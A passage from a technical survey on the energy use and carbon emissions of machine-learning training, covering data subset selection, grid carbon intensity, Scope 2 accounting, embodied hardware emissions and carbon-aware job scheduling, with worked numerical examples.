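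Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025), in *SubZeroCore*, point out that such methods train on the examples they aim to avoid. Their alternative needs no training and picks examples that cover the dataset while favouring typical ones over outliers. Tan and colleagues score examples with either an extra model trained on the dataset or an existing public image model. When trained on 70% of ImageNet, the version using the public model reached 72.8% accuracy, half a point below the version with the extra training. Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy (2025), in *Coresets from Trajectories*, also train on the full dataset first, but they found that a small network could choose the examples for a larger one with a loss in performance of under 1%.

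A team that reuses its subset can spread the cost of choosing it. The number of training runs needed to recover that cost is

K* = selection cost ÷ (cost of a full run − cost of a subset run)

Wilson and colleagues assume that selection takes as much time and energy as one full training run and that each later run uses 24 to 33% less energy, and conclude that the savings make up for selection after three to four runs. The break-even number of runs, K*, can depend on whether the team counts time or energy. For ResNet-50, K* is 2.5 in time and 3.04 in energy, so after three runs on the subset the team has saved time but is still very slightly behind on energy. For Swin-T, K* is about 4.1 to 4.2 on either measure, so the team breaks even during the fifth run.

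A team that needs only one model gains nothing from a method like Dyn-Unc, because the scoring run has already produced a model trained on all the data.

Yin and Rush examined the same trade-off in fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further for a particular purpose. They trained more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted the operations used for selecting data as well as for training. The selection method that needs the least arithmetic, almost none, matches words in the training examples against words in the target task. Another measures how well a language model predicts each example. LESS, which needs the most computation, calculates how training on each example would change the model and compares that with the change that would improve the model on the target task.

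LESS selects training data by calculating how each example would change the model, which takes about as many operations as training on the example once. By Yin and Rush's figures, LESS used about 8.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1.8 times as many as training the 7-billion-parameter model once on the entire dataset. For a single one-epoch run, selecting a subset and training on it therefore takes more operations than training on the entire dataset, however small the subset.

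The ranking of methods reversed depending on whether Yin and Rush held the number of training examples or the total number of operations constant. With the same number of examples, LESS consistently gave the best models. With the same number of operations, word matching and another method that needs little computation beat it at 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS became worthwhile at 70 billion parameters, where a 7-billion-parameter model did the scoring and selection took about a sixth as much computation as a full epoch of training. From curves fitted to the results, Yin and Rush estimate that the trained model has to be about ten times as large as the scoring model for LESS to be worthwhile, and five times as large for the surprise-based method. Reuse also helped, but with a 7-billion-parameter model LESS had to serve about 20 different tasks before it beat the methods that need less computation.

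### Eleven ways of choosing, with selection on the bill

Liu and Han ran the broadest comparison that counts selection time. They tested 11 ways of choosing a subset, two of them forms of random choice, on four image datasets, from CIFAR-10 (50,000 tiny pictures) to ImageNet-1K. The comparison took 1,674 training runs. They timed selection and training on one otherwise idle RTX 4090 so that the times would be comparable.

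One comparison used eight time budgets on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures. Each method used its best tested combination of subset size and epochs. At all 16 budgets, the best strategy was one that can start training immediately: a random subset with equal numbers from each class, a fresh random subset in every epoch, or the full dataset for fewer epochs.

Some of the margins were small. At the middle budget on CIFAR-10, training on all the data beat the best sophisticated method by 0.2 percentage points. When Liu and Han resampled their repeated runs, a sophisticated method won 12 of 216 comparisons there and none of 216 on Tiny ImageNet.

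The ImageNet comparison used strategies with similar total times. Herding, the strongest of the sophisticated methods in that comparison, picks images whose average features match the average of their class.

| Strategy | Share of data | Epochs | Selection, h | Training, h | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 100% | 26 | 0 | 10.11 | 64.77% |
| Random subset | 50% | 52 | 0 | 10.43 | 63.76% |
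| Herding | 30% | 40 | 5.45 | 5.02 | 59.94% |
| All data | 100% | 44 | 0 | 17.11 | 66.17% |
| Random subset | 70% | 63 | 0 | 17.36 | 65.83% |
| Herding | 50% | 59 | 5.45 | 11.83 | 64.12% |

Training on half the pictures for 52 epochs takes the same number of operations as training on all of them for 26. The run on all the data was a percentage point more accurate, and it finished 19 minutes sooner because each epoch adds a fixed overhead and it ran half as many. A team that wants to halve its training work can therefore halve the number of epochs, and should compare any smaller dataset with that option as well as with the original full-length run.

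Herding takes almost the same time to select a subset of any size, because it has to train a scoring model and examine every picture before it can discard any. A line fitted to the ImageNet timings gives 5.43 hours to choose 5% of the pictures and 5.49 hours to choose 70%. Across the four datasets, between 95.3% and 99.8% of Herding's selection time did not depend on the subset size. Very small subsets therefore save the most training time, but selection takes up the largest share of their total time. With 5% of ImageNet, selection took 62% to 77% of the total time for the sophisticated methods that Liu and Han timed.

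Examining less of the dataset can reduce the fixed overhead. In a trial on Tiny ImageNet, applying Herding to only a random half of the images preserved 92% of its accuracy advantage over random selection for a 5% subset and 73% for a 10% subset.

### Why a break-even below one run is not enough

Liu and Han also calculated K* for four methods on subsets of 10% and 30%, getting values between 0.07 and 0.31. By that measure, selection saves as much as it uses before the first run is over. This seems to contradict both the three to four runs that Wilson and colleagues reported and the results in which random selection did better.

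The two estimates differ because their inputs differ. In the benchmark, most of the scoring models trained for 40 epochs and a full run lasted 200, so selection took roughly a fifth of a full run. Training on a tenth of the data saved nearly 90% of a full run, which gives K* ≈ 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. Wilson and colleagues assumed that selection took five times as large a share of a full run and that the saving was about a third as large.

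Random choice still saves more time because K* compares the subset with a full-length run on all the data. A random subset of the same size saves the same training time and takes almost no time to select. Over K runs, a sophisticated method adds its selection time divided by K to each run. This extra time shrinks with reuse but never disappears, so the method is worth using only if it gives better accuracy than random choice.

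On Tiny ImageNet with a 10% subset, Herding was 3.91 percentage points more accurate than random choice, but the whole process took 2.65 times as long. Random choice could have matched its accuracy with about 14% of the data, and the time Herding spent on selection would have been enough to train on 30%. Even with Herding's selection time set to zero, the same method won at each of the 16 budgets, so Herding's accuracy was too low for its training time alone.

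K* also leaves out the accuracy lost by training on less data. Models trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, selected by herding, reached about 72% accuracy, against 95% for training on the full dataset. A subset can save enough resources in the first training run to make up for those used to select it, and still produce a model too inaccurate to be useful.

The benchmark measured time, not energy. Selection includes steps such as comparing images, which may draw more or less power than training. In the ImageNet comparison, total times were nearly equal, so Herding could have used noticeably less energy than full-data training only if its selection stage drew much less power, and it would still have been less accurate. More importantly, Liu and Han did not test Dyn-Unc or Tan and colleagues' method, which supply most of the evidence that a quarter of ImageNet is dispensable. Those methods beat random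 selection by 1.7 percentage points with 75% of the data and 1.1 points with 70%, respectively. Neither study compared accuracy under a time budget that included selection.

### Reuse, sharing and storage

Careful selection is easiest to justify when one person chooses the subset and many people train on it. Wilson and colleagues estimate that researchers trained 46,179 models from scratch on ImageNet-1K between 2017 and 2025. They calculate that releasing a dataset a quarter smaller from the start would have saved 1.4 to 1.9 GWh in training and storage. One selection run at 118 kWh would have been negligible by comparison.

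They describe their totals as lower bounds because they count only published work. But they also assume that every model trains for 300 epochs, and He and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 for 90. A 90-epoch run uses less than a third as much energy as a 300-epoch run, and the saving shrinks in the same proportion.

Storing less data saves little energy. At Wilson and colleagues' figure of 60 kWh per terabyte per year, one copy of ImageNet-1K takes 7.8 kWh a year, and a copy a quarter smaller saves about 2 kWh a year. A single 300-epoch ResNet-50 run on the smaller dataset saves about 39 kWh. The storage saving also depends on deleting the omitted images, and a laboratory that keeps the full dataset alongside the subset stores more than before. Selecting a subset does not reduce the energy already spent collecting the data.

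Sharing a subset among networks works only if a subset chosen with one network suits the others. He and colleagues chose 75% of ImageNet with Swin-T and used it to train two other networks, which lost 0.13 and 0.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with training on everything. Liu and Han found larger differences with much smaller subsets, choosing 10% of Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-18 and training ResNet-50 on it. Accuracy was 5.1 points higher with Herding's subset than with a random 10%, but 19.1 points lower with the subset chosen by EL2N, which keeps the examples that a barely trained model gets most wrong.

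The selection method in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* used about a ninth as much compute as pretraining one model with 1.7 billion parameters. Any number of later models can use the selected text, so spreading the selection across ten models of that size reduces the overhead from about 11% of pretraining compute to 1%. A team can also reuse a subset within a single project to try many settings before a final run. The benefit depends on whether the settings that do best on the subset also do best on the full dataset.

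### What a smaller dataset can lose

Selection becomes less reliable as subsets shrink. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) reports that methods which keep the most "important" examples do well when they remove a little data but worse than random choice when they remove a lot, because the examples they keep cover the dataset poorly. In Tan and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, EL2N and random choice both reached 72.2% accuracy with 70% of the data, but with 10%, random choice reached 52.3% and EL2N only 12.9%. The hardest pictures include many unusual or wrongly labelled ones, and a model trained on little else does not learn what ordinary examples look like.

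Average accuracy can also hide the loss of rare cases. A self-driving car needs examples of unusual road situations, but removing them might barely change its score on a test made up mostly of ordinary scenes. Wilson and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal. They add that a subset good enough for classification may not be good enough for a generative model, such as an image generator, which has to reproduce fine detail and uncommon kinds of images. They measured only image classifiers, so their results do not show how the same cut in data would affect a language model's training time, energy use or quality.

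## From energy to emissions

Training ResNet-50 for 300 epochs takes 118.2 kWh on all of ImageNet-1K and 79.4 kWh on three-quarters of it, if every epoch uses as much energy as those Wilson and colleagues measured. Training on the smaller dataset therefore uses 33% less electricity. This could avoid less than 1 kg of greenhouse gas emissions or more than 50 kg, depending on which power stations supply the data centre.

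### Why carbon intensity varies

A grid's carbon intensity is the average carbon intensity of the power stations that feed it, weighted by how much electricity each generates. Coal stations emit roughly a kilogram of CO2e per kilowatt-hour and modern gas-fired stations about half that. Wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear plants emit far less, mostly during construction. If a grid gets 60% of its electricity from wind at 10 g/kWh and 40% from gas at 450 g/kWh, its carbon intensity is 186 g/kWh. On a still day, when wind supplies only 20% and gas the rest, it rises to 362 g/kWh.

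Emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity differ between countries because of their geography and the power plants they have built. Wilson and colleagues cite a spread of more than 60-fold, from 21 g/kWh in Lesotho, which relies on hydropower, to 1,310 g/kWh in Turkmenistan, which runs on fossil fuel.

Within a country, carbon intensity varies with the weather and the demand for power. Solar output stops in the evening as households start cooking, and grid operators fill the gap with sources they can switch on, often gas. Wright and colleagues plotted grid data from 2019 to 2023 for Denmark, London and Edinburgh. Average carbon intensity differed greatly between the three places, and in each it varied widely and had several peaks. London and Edinburgh are in the same country, so a national average can be wrong for both.

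All these figures are averages over every running plant, not marginal emissions, which come from the plants that respond when a job adds to demand.

### One training run on three grids

The table multiplies the electricity of the two ResNet-50 runs by the carbon intensity of each grid.

| Grid | Carbon intensity, g/kWh | All the data (118.2 kWh) | Three-quarters (79.4 kWh) | Emissions saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
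| Lesotho | 21 | 2.5 kg | 1.7 kg | 0.8 kg |
| World average | 445 | 52.6 kg | 35.3 kg | 17.3 kg |
| Turkmenistan | 1,310 | 154.8 kg | 104.0 kg | 50.8 kg |

On any one grid, using the smaller dataset cuts both energy use and emissions by 33%. But the emissions saving in kilograms is 62 times as large in Turkmenistan as in Lesotho.

The choice of grid can change emissions far more than removing a quarter of the data does. Training on all the data in Lesotho emits 2.5 kg, while training on three-quarters of it in Turkmenistan emits 104 kg, about 42 times as much. Moving the full run from an average grid to Lesotho's cuts its emissions by 95%. Removing a quarter of the data saves no emissions if the run also moves to a grid with 49% higher carbon intensity, because the full run uses 1.49 times as much energy (118.2 kWh against 79.4 kWh).

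The assumed grid also dominates emissions estimates for runs whose location is uncertain. Wilson and colleagues estimate that training on ImageNet-1K and storing it used 5.82 GWh of electricity, which would emit 2,589 tonnes of CO2e at the world average, 122 tonnes on Lesotho's grid and 7,624 tonnes on Turkmenistan's. They also estimate that a dataset a quarter smaller would have saved 621 to 854 tonnes at the world average. On Lesotho's grid, the same electricity saving would avoid only about 29 to 40 tonnes.

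A wrong guess about the grid can also distort the emissions estimate for a single model. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, was trained in France, where nuclear plants generate most of the electricity. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated its emissions at 220 tonnes using a general method applied to hundreds of models. Published figures are 50 to 80 tonnes, and Morand and colleagues attribute the gap to their assumptions about where BLOOM was trained and what electricity it used.

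### The hour and the season

Wright and colleagues calculated what training each of the 423,624 EC-NAS image networks would have emitted in Denmark. They spread each network's training energy evenly over a chosen period and multiplied the energy used in each five-minute interval by the Danish grid's carbon intensity at that time. They then repeated the calculation with an average intensity from ElectricityMaps, a service that collects grid data from around the world.

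The networks and their energy use were the same each time, but emissions differed greatly with the time of year and time of day when training started. The ElectricityMaps average and the true yearly averages were both far from the real-time values, so an estimate based on an average could be much too high or too low. Wright and colleagues present the results as plots without emission totals, so the replay is good evidence that timing matters in Denmark but does not give a typical error that other studies could use.

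The EC-NAS networks are an extreme case because they train quickly. Even the most accurate ones took about 43 minutes, so a whole run can fall within one windy or windless hour. The ResNet-50 run on all of ImageNet takes eight and a half days, long enough for the differences between day and night to average out, but a windless week or a dark month would still affect its emissions.

Timing can also change the percentage of emissions that a method saves, because a faster run ends earlier and so draws on the grid at different hours. The ResNet-50 run on three-quarters of ImageNet takes about five days. Suppose it starts at the same time as the run on the full dataset, and the grid's carbon intensity is 300 g/kWh for five calm days, then 100 g/kWh once the wind picks up. The short run emits 23.8 kg. The long run uses 40% of its electricity after the wind picks up and emits 25.9 kg, so the smaller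 dataset saves only 8%. If the windy days come first, the short run emits 7.9 kg and the long run 21.3 kg, a saving of 63%.

The energy saving is 33% in both cases, and using a yearly average carbon intensity would give a 33% saving in emissions as well. The yearly average is better for judging the method, because the weather in any one week is a matter of chance, while hourly figures are better for reporting what a particular run emitted.

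### Two figures for one kilowatt-hour

A company can also calculate the emissions of the same electricity in two ways, and most large companies report both. The rules come from the GHG (Greenhouse Gas) Protocol, a partnership between the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Emissions from purchased electricity, steam, heat and cooling form a category called Scope 2. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines the two methods:

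- **Location-based:** the company multiplies its electricity use by the average carbon intensity of the grids where it operates.
- **Market-based:** the company uses the emissions of the electricity it has chosen to buy, as shown by its contracts and certificates.

A certificate typically stands for one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, and only its owner may claim that generation. The electricity still flows through the shared grid, so the certificate does not change which plants physically supply the data centre.

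According to Elsworth and colleagues, Google's electricity in 2024 had a location-based intensity of 345 g/kWh. Accounting for purchases of clean energy gave a market-based intensity of 94 g/kWh. At those rates, the ResNet-50 run on all of ImageNet would emit 40.8 kg by the location-based method and 11.1 kg by the market-based one. The run on three-quarters of the data would emit 27.4 kg and 7.5 kg, respectively. Comparing the location-based 27.4 kg with the market-based 11.1 kg would wrongly suggest that training on less data more than doubles emissions.

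Trends in carbon intensity also depend on the accounting method. Between 2023 and 2024, Google's location-based intensity fell by 6%, from 366 to 345 g/kWh, while its market-based intensity fell by 30%, from 135 to 94 g/kWh. Google used the market-based figures when it calculated that emissions per Gemini prompt had fallen 44-fold in a year. The electricity part of those emissions fell 47-fold by this method, but would have fallen about 35-fold by the location-based one.

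The location-based and market-based methods should give the same total when everyone on a grid follows the rules. Suppose a grid generates 100 kWh, half from wind with no emissions and half from gas at 400 g/kWh, and two companies use 50 kWh each. The gas plant emits 20 kg. Under the location-based method, each company reports 10 kg. Under the market-based method, a company that buys certificates for all the wind power reports zero, and the other should report 20 kg because only gas power is left.

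Accountants call the emission rate of the unclaimed electricity the residual mix. If the second company uses the grid average instead, it reports 10 kg, and no one reports the other 10 kg.

### Hourly matching and the revision of the rules

The current Scope 2 rules, which date from 2015, require companies to match certificates to their electricity use "as close as possible" in time, and in practice companies usually match over a whole year. Suppose a data centre uses 100 kWh every hour, or 2,400 kWh a day, and its owner buys certificates for 2,400 kWh of solar power, generated at 300 kWh an hour over eight daylight hours. With annual matching, the certificates cover all the electricity and the owner reports zero emissions. With hourly matching, they cover 100 kWh in each of the eight hours, or 800 kWh. At 400 g/kWh, the other 1,600 kWh would add 640 kg a day to the owner's reported emissions.

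GHG Protocol acknowledges that companies can report zero emissions based on certificates that may do nothing to clean up the grid. Between October 2025 and January 2026 it consulted on a revision with two main changes to the market-based method. Large organisations would have to match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, and the clean power would have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to them. For electricity without a certificate or similar claim, companies would have to use the residual mix or, where nobody publishes one, the emission rate of fossil fuel plants. This would end the use of the grid average, which leaves some emissions uncounted in the two-company example.

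The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching, according to *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* from Trellis, a sustainability news outlet. Opponents mostly feared that the requirement would discourage companies from buying clean energy, or that the data and audits would be too much work. Many argued that the market-based method records what a company buys, so it needs no physical link to what the company uses. Supporters replied that matching by time and place makes the accounts more accurate and directs money towards new clean plants.

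In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's standards board asked its technical working group to develop several market-based approaches that reflect these different views of what the method is for. The timetable has also lengthened because the organisation is merging its corporate rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). GHG Protocol plans a joint consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard in the fourth quarter of 2028. Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines* says it is unclear whether a separate draft of the Scope 2 changes will come before the consultation. The 2015 rules apply for now.

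The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now in its new net-zero standard. But it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour (Susan Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*). Google already tracks clean energy by the hour with "granular" certificates, which record when the power was generated (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

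The location-based method may change as well. The consultation proposed that companies use the most precise emission factor, by place and time, that is free, public and credible. Respondents were split. If the proposal is adopted, a company that switches from a yearly to an hourly factor will report different emissions for the same job, as in the Danish replay.

### Emissions from making the hardware

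Embodied emissions come from mining and refining materials, making chips and servers, transporting and installing them, constructing the building, and disposing of the equipment. Few published figures cover all of this. Morand and colleagues estimate a graphics card's embodied emissions from the size of its processor, the amount of memory and a fixed allowance for the other components, then add those of the server around it. They leave out disposal because good data are lacking. They find that newer cards, which do more computing per joule, cause more emissions in manufacture.

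Calculating a single job's part of these emissions means spreading them over the hardware's working life:

job's embodied emissions = emissions from making the hardware × (hours the job reserves ÷ hours of use over the hardware's life)

The formula for embodied emissions uses the time a job reserves the hardware, not the energy the job uses. A job that reserves a GPU for ten hours keeps other jobs off it for that time, whether the GPU is calculating, waiting for data or running at a low clock speed. Elsworth and colleagues therefore attribute the 36-fold fall in Gemini's embodied emissions per prompt to fewer machine-hours per prompt.

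The manufacturing emissions assigned to each hour of a chip's use depend heavily on its assumed lifetime. If an operator retires the chip after three years instead of six, the emissions per hour double. They also double if jobs reserve the chip for half as many hours over the same lifetime.

To estimate the emissions of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, Morand and colleagues assume 57 million GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, a PUE of 1.2 and the average carbon intensity of American electricity.

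| Part of the estimate | Electricity, GWh | Emissions, thousand tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Making the hardware | – | 3.3 |
| Running the servers | 27.4 | 10.2 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Hardware manufacturing accounts for about a fifth of total emissions. Morand and colleagues estimated electricity use from the GPUs' rated power, but real jobs often draw less. If actual electricity use were 20% lower, manufacturing's share would rise to about a quarter.

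Across the models they examined, the embodied share ranged from 12% to 58%, with a median of 23%. They write that most shares were around a third, but in their table the middle half fall between 19% and 25%. Most of the variation came from the carbon intensity of the electricity. Other estimates are similar. BLOOM's embodied share was 22%, or 11.2 tonnes, in a study that Wright and colleagues cite, and Wu and colleagues found a ratio of operational to embodied emissions of about two to one for a translation model at Meta.

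Company-wide embodied shares can be much higher. Wu and colleagues estimate that construction and hardware manufacturing made up 68% of Meta's data-centre emissions in 2022, 47% of Google's and 40% of Microsoft's. A growing company buys equipment faster than its old equipment wears out, and corporate accounts record the emissions from making equipment in the year of purchase instead of spreading them over its life. These percentages are therefore a poor guide to the embodied share of one job's emissions.

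### What a fixed share does to a saving

Embodied emissions dilute a saving in electricity unless the change also cuts the hours that the job reserves. In general,

saving in total emissions = (1 − e) × saving in energy + e × saving in reserved hours

where e is the embodied share before the change and the grid stays the same.

The GPT-4 estimate implies about 58 g of embodied emissions per GPU-hour. Wilson and colleagues also used A100s, so at the same rate the ResNet-50 run, which reserves one GPU for 203.5 hours, has embodied emissions of roughly 11.8 kg. The table compares two changes to that run. One is a hypothetical adjustment, such as a lower clock speed on memory-limited work, that saves 30% of the electricity without changing the number of hours. The other is training on three-quarters of the data, which saves 33% of the electricity and 40% of the hours.

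| Grid | Total emissions | Embodied share | Saving from 30% less electricity, same hours | Saving from three-quarters of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkmenistan, 1,310 g/kWh | 166.6 kg | 7% | 28% | 33% |
| World average, 445 g/kWh | 64.4 kg | 18% | 25% | 34% |
| Lesotho, 21 g/kWh | 14.3 kg | 83% | 5% | 39% |

As electricity gets cleaner, hardware manufacturing makes up a larger share of total emissions, so saving electricity reduces the total by less. In Lesotho, a 30% cut in electricity lowers total emissions by only 5%, because most of them come from manufacturing. Training on less data cuts emissions by a larger percentage there than anywhere else, because it reduces reserved accelerator-hours by even more than electricity. On a clean grid, the percentage saved in accelerator-hours therefore predicts the percentage saved in emissions better than the percentage saved in kilowatt-hours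 does.

The 58 g figure is uncertain because it is based on modelled parts and an assumed lifetime. If the rate were half that, embodied emissions would make up 10% of the total on the average grid instead of 18%, and the 30% electricity saving would cut total emissions by 27%.

Buying clean power lowers the electricity emissions reported under market-based accounting, which raises the share from hardware manufacture. For the median Gemini prompt, Elsworth and colleagues report 0.023 g CO2e from electricity by this method and 0.010 g from other sources, mainly hardware manufacture, so the other sources make up 30% of the total. At Google's location-based intensity of 345 g/kWh, electricity would account for 0.083 g and the other sources for only 11% of the total.

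Embodied emissions make up an especially large share of the lifetime emissions of devices that use little electricity. Manufacturing accounted for 83% of the lifetime emissions of an iPhone 15 Pro, according to Wu and colleagues, so a more efficient model running on a phone can save only a small part of the phone's emissions.

### Replacing chips early

A more efficient chip saves electricity, but making it causes emissions, so whether replacing a working chip lowers total emissions depends on the carbon intensity of the grid. Suppose, with invented figures, that making a new accelerator and its share of a server emits 1,000 kg of CO2e. The new accelerator uses 2,000 kWh a year to do work that takes the old one 4,000 kWh.

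On an average grid, the new chip saves 890 kg of emissions a year and makes up for those from its manufacture in just over 13 months. In Turkmenistan this takes less than five months. In Lesotho the chip saves 42 kg a year and would need about 24 years, several times the working life of an accelerator.

Replacing chips more often also means making more of them. An operator who buys a new accelerator every three years instead of every six adds an average of 167 kg of embodied emissions a year. On an average grid, the shorter cycle lowers total emissions if it saves more than 375 kWh a year. On Lesotho's low-carbon grid, it would have to save more than 7,900 kWh, nearly twice what the old chip uses in a year.

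Google researchers argued in 2022 that frequent hardware updates would shrink the carbon footprint of training. Morand and colleagues object that replacing equipment early partly shifts the damage from using chips to making them, and uses up more metals. They add that moving data centres to cleaner grids could shorten the life of existing buildings, which have embodied emissions of their own. Wu and colleagues say the best replacement interval depends on the hardware's design and how much more efficient the new generation is.

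The efficiency gain has to hold for the operator's own workload. Huber and colleagues' weather model took 25% less time on H100s than on A100s but used no less energy, so replacing the A100s for that job alone would not have reduced emissions from electricity. The shorter run would have lowered the job's embodied emissions only if embodied emissions per hour were less than about a third higher for an H100 than for an A100.

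If another team keeps using the old chip, the new one adds to the number of machines drawing power. Its electricity saving then counts only if the old chip would otherwise have done the same work.

### Emissions that have already happened

Spreading a chip's manufacturing emissions over its life assigns responsibility for them, but it can mislead an operator who uses it to decide where to run a job. The emissions from making an installed chip are what economists call a sunk cost, because they have already happened and no later decision can reduce them.

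Suppose a ten-hour job can run on either of two idle GPUs in a cluster. The older GPU would use 5 kWh and has embodied emissions of 10 g per hour. The newer one would use 4 kWh and has embodied emissions of 80 g per hour. The grid's carbon intensity is 300 g/kWh.

| | Older GPU | Newer GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,500 g | 1,200 g |
| Assigned embodied emissions | 100 g | 800 g |
| Total on paper | 1,600 g | 2,000 g |

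A scheduling program that minimises the reported total would choose the older GPU. Both GPUs already exist, so the choice affects only the emissions from electricity, which are 300 g higher with the older GPU. A program that made this choice for every job would raise the cluster's emissions while reporting a reduction.

The argument applies to hardware that an operator already owns. Before a purchase, the emissions from making a chip are still avoidable, so the decision should account for them along with the electricity the chip will use. If jobs need fewer hours on a crowded cluster, the operator may be able to buy fewer chips next year, which would reduce embodied emissions. If the operator buys the same number anyway, a job that reserves 40% fewer hours is assigned lower embodied emissions, but factories emit as much as before.

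## Running jobs at other times and places

An operator can't undo the emissions from making a chip, but can still lower the emissions from running it by choosing when and where each job runs. Engineers call the program that assigns jobs to machines a scheduler. A carbon-aware scheduler also considers the grid's carbon intensity, and it can cut a job's emissions in four ways without cutting the arithmetic:

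- pause the job until the grid is cleaner
- use more machines in clean hours
- run the chips faster in clean hours and slower in dirty ones
- move the job to a data centre on a cleaner grid

Each of these usually adds energy, so

new emissions ÷ old emissions = (new energy ÷ old energy) × (new mean carbon intensity ÷ old mean carbon intensity)

A job that uses 20% more energy breaks even only if its electricity is 17% cleaner on average.

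Hanafy, Bostandoost and colleagues (2023), in *The War of the Efficiencies*, simulated the first three methods and compared the carbon saved with the energy added, using hourly carbon intensity figures for Ontario, Canada, from 2020 to 2022. Their schedulers had perfect knowledge of future carbon intensity, so the savings are optimistic.

### Pausing until the grid is cleaner

To pause a job, the scheduler saves a checkpoint and stops the program, then loads the checkpoint later to resume. *Let's Wait Awhile* (Wiesner, Behnke and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that takes a job's length and deadline and runs the job in the cleanest hours before the deadline. Many later studies use this method for comparison. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a related system that Google built for its own data centres. The system forecasts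 the next day's carbon intensity and demand, then limits each cluster's capacity in the dirty hours so that flexible work waits.

A machine draws power while it saves and restores a checkpoint, but the job makes no progress. Suppose a server draws 1 kW and takes ten minutes to save a checkpoint and ten minutes to restore it. Moving three hours of work from an evening at 400 g/kWh to a night at 300 g/kWh avoids 300 g of emissions. The checkpoint adds about 117 g, so the net saving is 183 g. Moving only one hour of work avoids 100 g, so total emissions rise by 17 g.

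Hanafy and colleagues simulated a 24-hour job with five, ten or fifteen minutes for each step and deadlines of 24 to 72 hours. Later deadlines gave the scheduler more clean hours to choose from and saved more carbon, but the job also stopped more often and used more energy, lowering energy efficiency by at most about 6%. The scheduler picked hours without considering the overhead of pausing, which the results did include, so some pauses may have added more carbon than they saved.

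Waiting is often a bigger drawback than the added energy. Hanafy, Sukprasert and colleagues found that cutting the emissions of flexible jobs in California by 29.2% meant extending their deadline by 24 hours (*Untangling the Carbon-Cost Tradeoffs and Stampede Effect Challenges in Cloud Computing*, 2026). Users who gave up about 4% of the carbon savings could halve the performance penalty, because jobs may have to wait a long time for the last few clean hours.

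### More machines in clean hours

A job that stops when electricity is carbon-intensive can make up the time by running on several machines when it is cleaner. This takes extra energy because the job doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of machines, as happened when Huber and colleagues spread their weather model over more GPUs.

Hanafy and colleagues simulated jobs that had to finish as soon as one machine running continuously would have finished them. A job that scaled very well gained 68% in carbon efficiency (work per kilogram of emissions) and lost 15% in energy efficiency, so it emitted about 40% less carbon but used about 18% more energy. A moderately scaling job gained 34% and lost more than 25%, so it emitted about 25% less carbon but used at least a third more energy. The schedule that used the least energy ran on one machine throughout, and it did not emit the least carbon.

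Adding machines helps only up to a point. Suppose a job takes 24 hours on one machine that draws 1 kW. A second machine adds 85% of the first one's speed, a third adds 70%, and each further machine adds 15 percentage points less than the one before, much like the moderately scaling job above. Each day, the grid's carbon intensity is 100 g/kWh for six hours, 150 g/kWh for six hours and 300 g/kWh for twelve hours. The scheduler uses the cleanest hours first.

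| Machines | Hours running | Energy, kWh | Emissions, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 5.10 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 25.9 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 28.2 | 3.34 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 31.0 | 3.45 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 34.3 | 3.64 |

Emissions are lowest with three machines, 35% below those of a single machine. A fourth machine lets the job skip more of the 150 g hours, but the electricity it saves there is only slightly dirtier than the electricity it adds in the cleanest hours. With more than three machines, the added energy outweighs the benefit of cleaner electricity. Hanafy and colleagues found the same pattern for all three of their scaling profiles.

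### Faster clocks in clean hours

The scheduler can't stop some jobs, but it can still run them at different speeds. A chip's energy use is U-shaped in clock speed, so running a job faster or slower than the speed that uses the least energy increases its energy use.

Hanafy and colleagues modelled a server with an Intel Xeon processor that can run at 0.9 to 2.1 GHz. Compute-limited work used the least energy at a steady clock speed of about 1.3 GHz. Its carbon emissions were lowest when the processor ran at about 1.7 GHz while carbon intensity was below its average for the job's running period, and at about 1.0 GHz while it was above. Saving energy and saving carbon conflicted less for a job that spent 70% of its time on input and output, because lower clock speeds did both.

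Running a chip faster when the grid is clean and slower when it is dirty can cut emissions even though it uses more energy. Suppose the model chip from the section on running time and energy, with 100 W of static power and up to 300 W of dynamic power, runs compute-limited work for 24 hours, half of them at 100 g/kWh and half at 400 g/kWh. At a steady 55% of full clock, it uses 3.60 kWh and emits 900 g. At 73% in the clean hours and 37% in the dirty ones, it does the same work in the same time with 11% more energy (3.98 kWh) and 10% lower emissions (813 g). On a chip whose voltage stops falling at 70% of full clock, close to where the A100's does, the emissions saving would be about 8%.

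### Moving the job elsewhere

Carbon intensity usually differs more between regions than between hours, so moving a job can save far more carbon than delaying it. Moving a training job requires saving a checkpoint, sending it over the network and restarting the job in the new region. The dataset must also be copied there or already be stored in both places, and both transfer and storage use energy. Hanafy and colleagues described this overhead but did not measure it.

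Pan, Bian and Shahrad (2026), in *GreenPASS*, counted the emissions from moving and storing data in a simulation of about 70,000 jobs from a week of records at an Alibaba GPU cluster. They assigned the jobs' users to Virginia, California, Texas and Ontario and let a scheduler move work between the four. Total emissions fell as users accepted longer delays, then levelled off because these data emissions offset the benefit of moving more jobs. There was little reason to move jobs out of Ontario, since its grid was the cleanest most of the time. The simulation assumed that every region had room for all the jobs sent there.

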